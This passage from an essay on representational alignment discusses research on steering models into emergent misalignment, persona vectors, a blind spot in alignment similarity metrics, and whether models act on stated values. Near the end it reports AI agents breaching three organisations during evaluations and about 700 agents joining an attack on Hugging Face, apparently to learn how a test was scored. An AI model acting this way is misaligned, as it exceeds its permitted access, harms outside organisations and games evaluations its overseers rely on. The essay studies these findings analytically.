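Researchers selected about 30 features per model by meaning and steered the model with each one. About a fifth of these features produced misalignment. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62 percent of its answers misaligned (149 of 240), while harmful fine-tuning had reached at most 35 percent. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1 percent.

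The 62 percent figure is the best result across many features and steering strengths, so it shows steering at its most effective. A comparison with randomly chosen features is more representative. In the other three models, the average best misalignment rate was between 0.06 and 0.20 percent for random features and between 2.2 and 4.6 percent for features chosen by meaning. The difference is clear, but most features with a suggestive description had little effect. How much a feature's activity changed during training also didn't predict how well it worked for steering.

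Work by Anthropic and others in 2025 reached a similar result with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting these vectors, either during training or when the finished model is answering questions, changes how much emergent misalignment the model shows. Developers could therefore use the vectors to limit the damage from a bad set of training examples.

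Steering also reveals a blind spot in the measures that researchers use for representational alignment. It adds the same amount, $\alpha d$, to the activity $h_i$ for every item $i$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The difference between any two items therefore stays the same:

$$(h_i + \alpha d) - (h_j + \alpha d) = h_i - h_j$$

Steering doesn't change the straight-line distances between items at the layer where it is applied. An RSA based on those distances would give the steered model the same score as before, and so would CKA, which is unaffected by shifts of this kind. Later layers may well differ, but a researcher who checked only the steered layer could find a perfect match between a harmless model and one that gives malicious advice most of the time.

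### Learning about villains without becoming one

These features probably come from human writing, which depicts villains as well as decent people, so a model that learns human concepts well also learns what villains are like. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination.

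Yet fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned. Training on the same content clearly changed the models' behaviour when a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers, so the format or the machine-written phrasing must matter, though the experiment can't show which matters more. Wang and colleagues also found that incorrect human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

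More text about villains didn't make the models act like villains, and knowing what decent people do may likewise not make a model act decently. In both cases, it seems to matter whether training teaches the model to behave that way as well as to describe the behavior.

What a model represents before narrow fine-tuning may still affect how it misbehaves afterwards. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The paper describes some of these signals as only potential ones. If they prove reliable, developers could use them to find likely problems before fine-tuning begins.

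### Do models act on the values they state?

People's values are related to what they do, though not perfectly. Someone who cares about tradition tends to give to different charities from someone who cares about equality. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (May 2026), Yehudai, Rozen and Gera tested whether language models reproduce these relationships.

The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones are opposite. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of the ten, such as power. Each model then answered a questionnaire about values and, separately, five about behaviour. The researchers combined the answers to imitate a human population, in which about half of people have no single dominant value. Answers given without a value prompt represented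 those people.

For each model, they made a table of correlations, with a row for each value and a column for each behaviour. They then correlated that table with the equivalent one from studies of people.

| Behaviour questionnaire | Average over seven models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing money in a charity game | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
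| Personality | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Choice of charitable cause | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

Most of the models clearly reproduced much of the human pattern. But these scores compare only the pattern of correlations, not their strength or the amount given. Suppose that in people, three values correlate with giving to charity at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. A model with correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 would score a perfect 1, although its giving would follow its values far more closely than people's giving follows theirs. A model that always gave half as much as people could also score 1, because halving every gift leaves the correlations unchanged.

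Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether models act on values they know. Instead of naming a value, the researchers showed each model a completed values questionnaire, so it had to infer the values and then answer accordingly. The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Qwen3-235B may have failed to infer the values, or it may have inferred them without using them, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

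The study also measured "behaviour" only through answers to questions. The models gave away no real money, and language models learn from text how to describe what a generous person would do. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states. Their results show that models have learned how values and conduct go together in people and can produce matching answers when told which value to adopt, but not that models act on values of their own without such an instruction.

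Earlier tests without such instructions have given mixed results. Yehudai and colleagues, who reviewed that work, report that studies disagree about whether models hold consistent values, and that the context of a conversation strongly affects the values a model expresses. A robot that says it cares about animals might say something else after a long conversation about pest control, and the family could learn little from either statement about what it would do with the lizard.

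### Agents that exceeded their limits

Some evidence about how AI systems behave comes from agents that acted on real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

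These agents were capable enough to break into real companies and did so, which is evidence against the hope that more capable systems will respect people's limits simply because they understand more. The incidents are much weaker evidence about representational alignment, because nobody measured how closely the agents' representations matched people's. An agent might have represented the limit as people do and crossed it anyway, or it might never have represented its target as off limits.

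### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Sharing people's representations is not enough to make a system act acceptably. Bostrom's argument shows that a system could represent human values without pursuing them, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small intervention can change a real model's behaviour. Steering or fine-tuning a model does change some of its representations, as a critic could point out. But if sharing people's representations has to include sharing their motivations, then the claim that it leads to human-compatible behaviour is true by definition and does not help developers achieve that behaviour.

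Whether a system needs to share people's representations depends on its job. A robot that stops whenever something on the floor moves will avoid stepping on a running lizard without any concept of an animal. No such rule covers everything that might happen in a home, so a robot with more freedom would need to be able to tell what people would mind. But it could do that without organising the whole world as they do, just as an observer can work out what someone wants by modelling that person's mental map without sharing it.

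The remaining possibility is that representational alignment is helpful, which is how Wynn and colleagues describe it after their bandit experiments. Those experiments could not have revealed a gap between knowing human values and acting on them, because the researchers gave every learner the human scores as its reward, so each was already trying to do what people approved of.

Human-like similarities would also help a learner with a bad reward to generalise harmful behaviour. If someone had rewarded the two thefts in the earlier calculation with +2 each instead of penalising them, the learner with human-like similarities would have predicted +1.6 for a third theft and sought more opportunities to steal. The learner with alien similarities would have predicted only +0.27. Emergent misalignment may be partly a case of this, since a model that groups harmful acts as people do can easily generalise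 from writing insecure code to other kinds of harm.

Researchers could test this by measuring how closely a model's similarity judgements about actions match people's, fine-tuning the model on insecure code, and then measuring again. If its behaviour got worse but its judgements stayed the same, the problem would lie in how the model uses its representations. If models with more human-like judgements became more broadly misaligned after the fine-tuning, developers would have a reason to check the training data especially carefully before making a model's representations more human-like.
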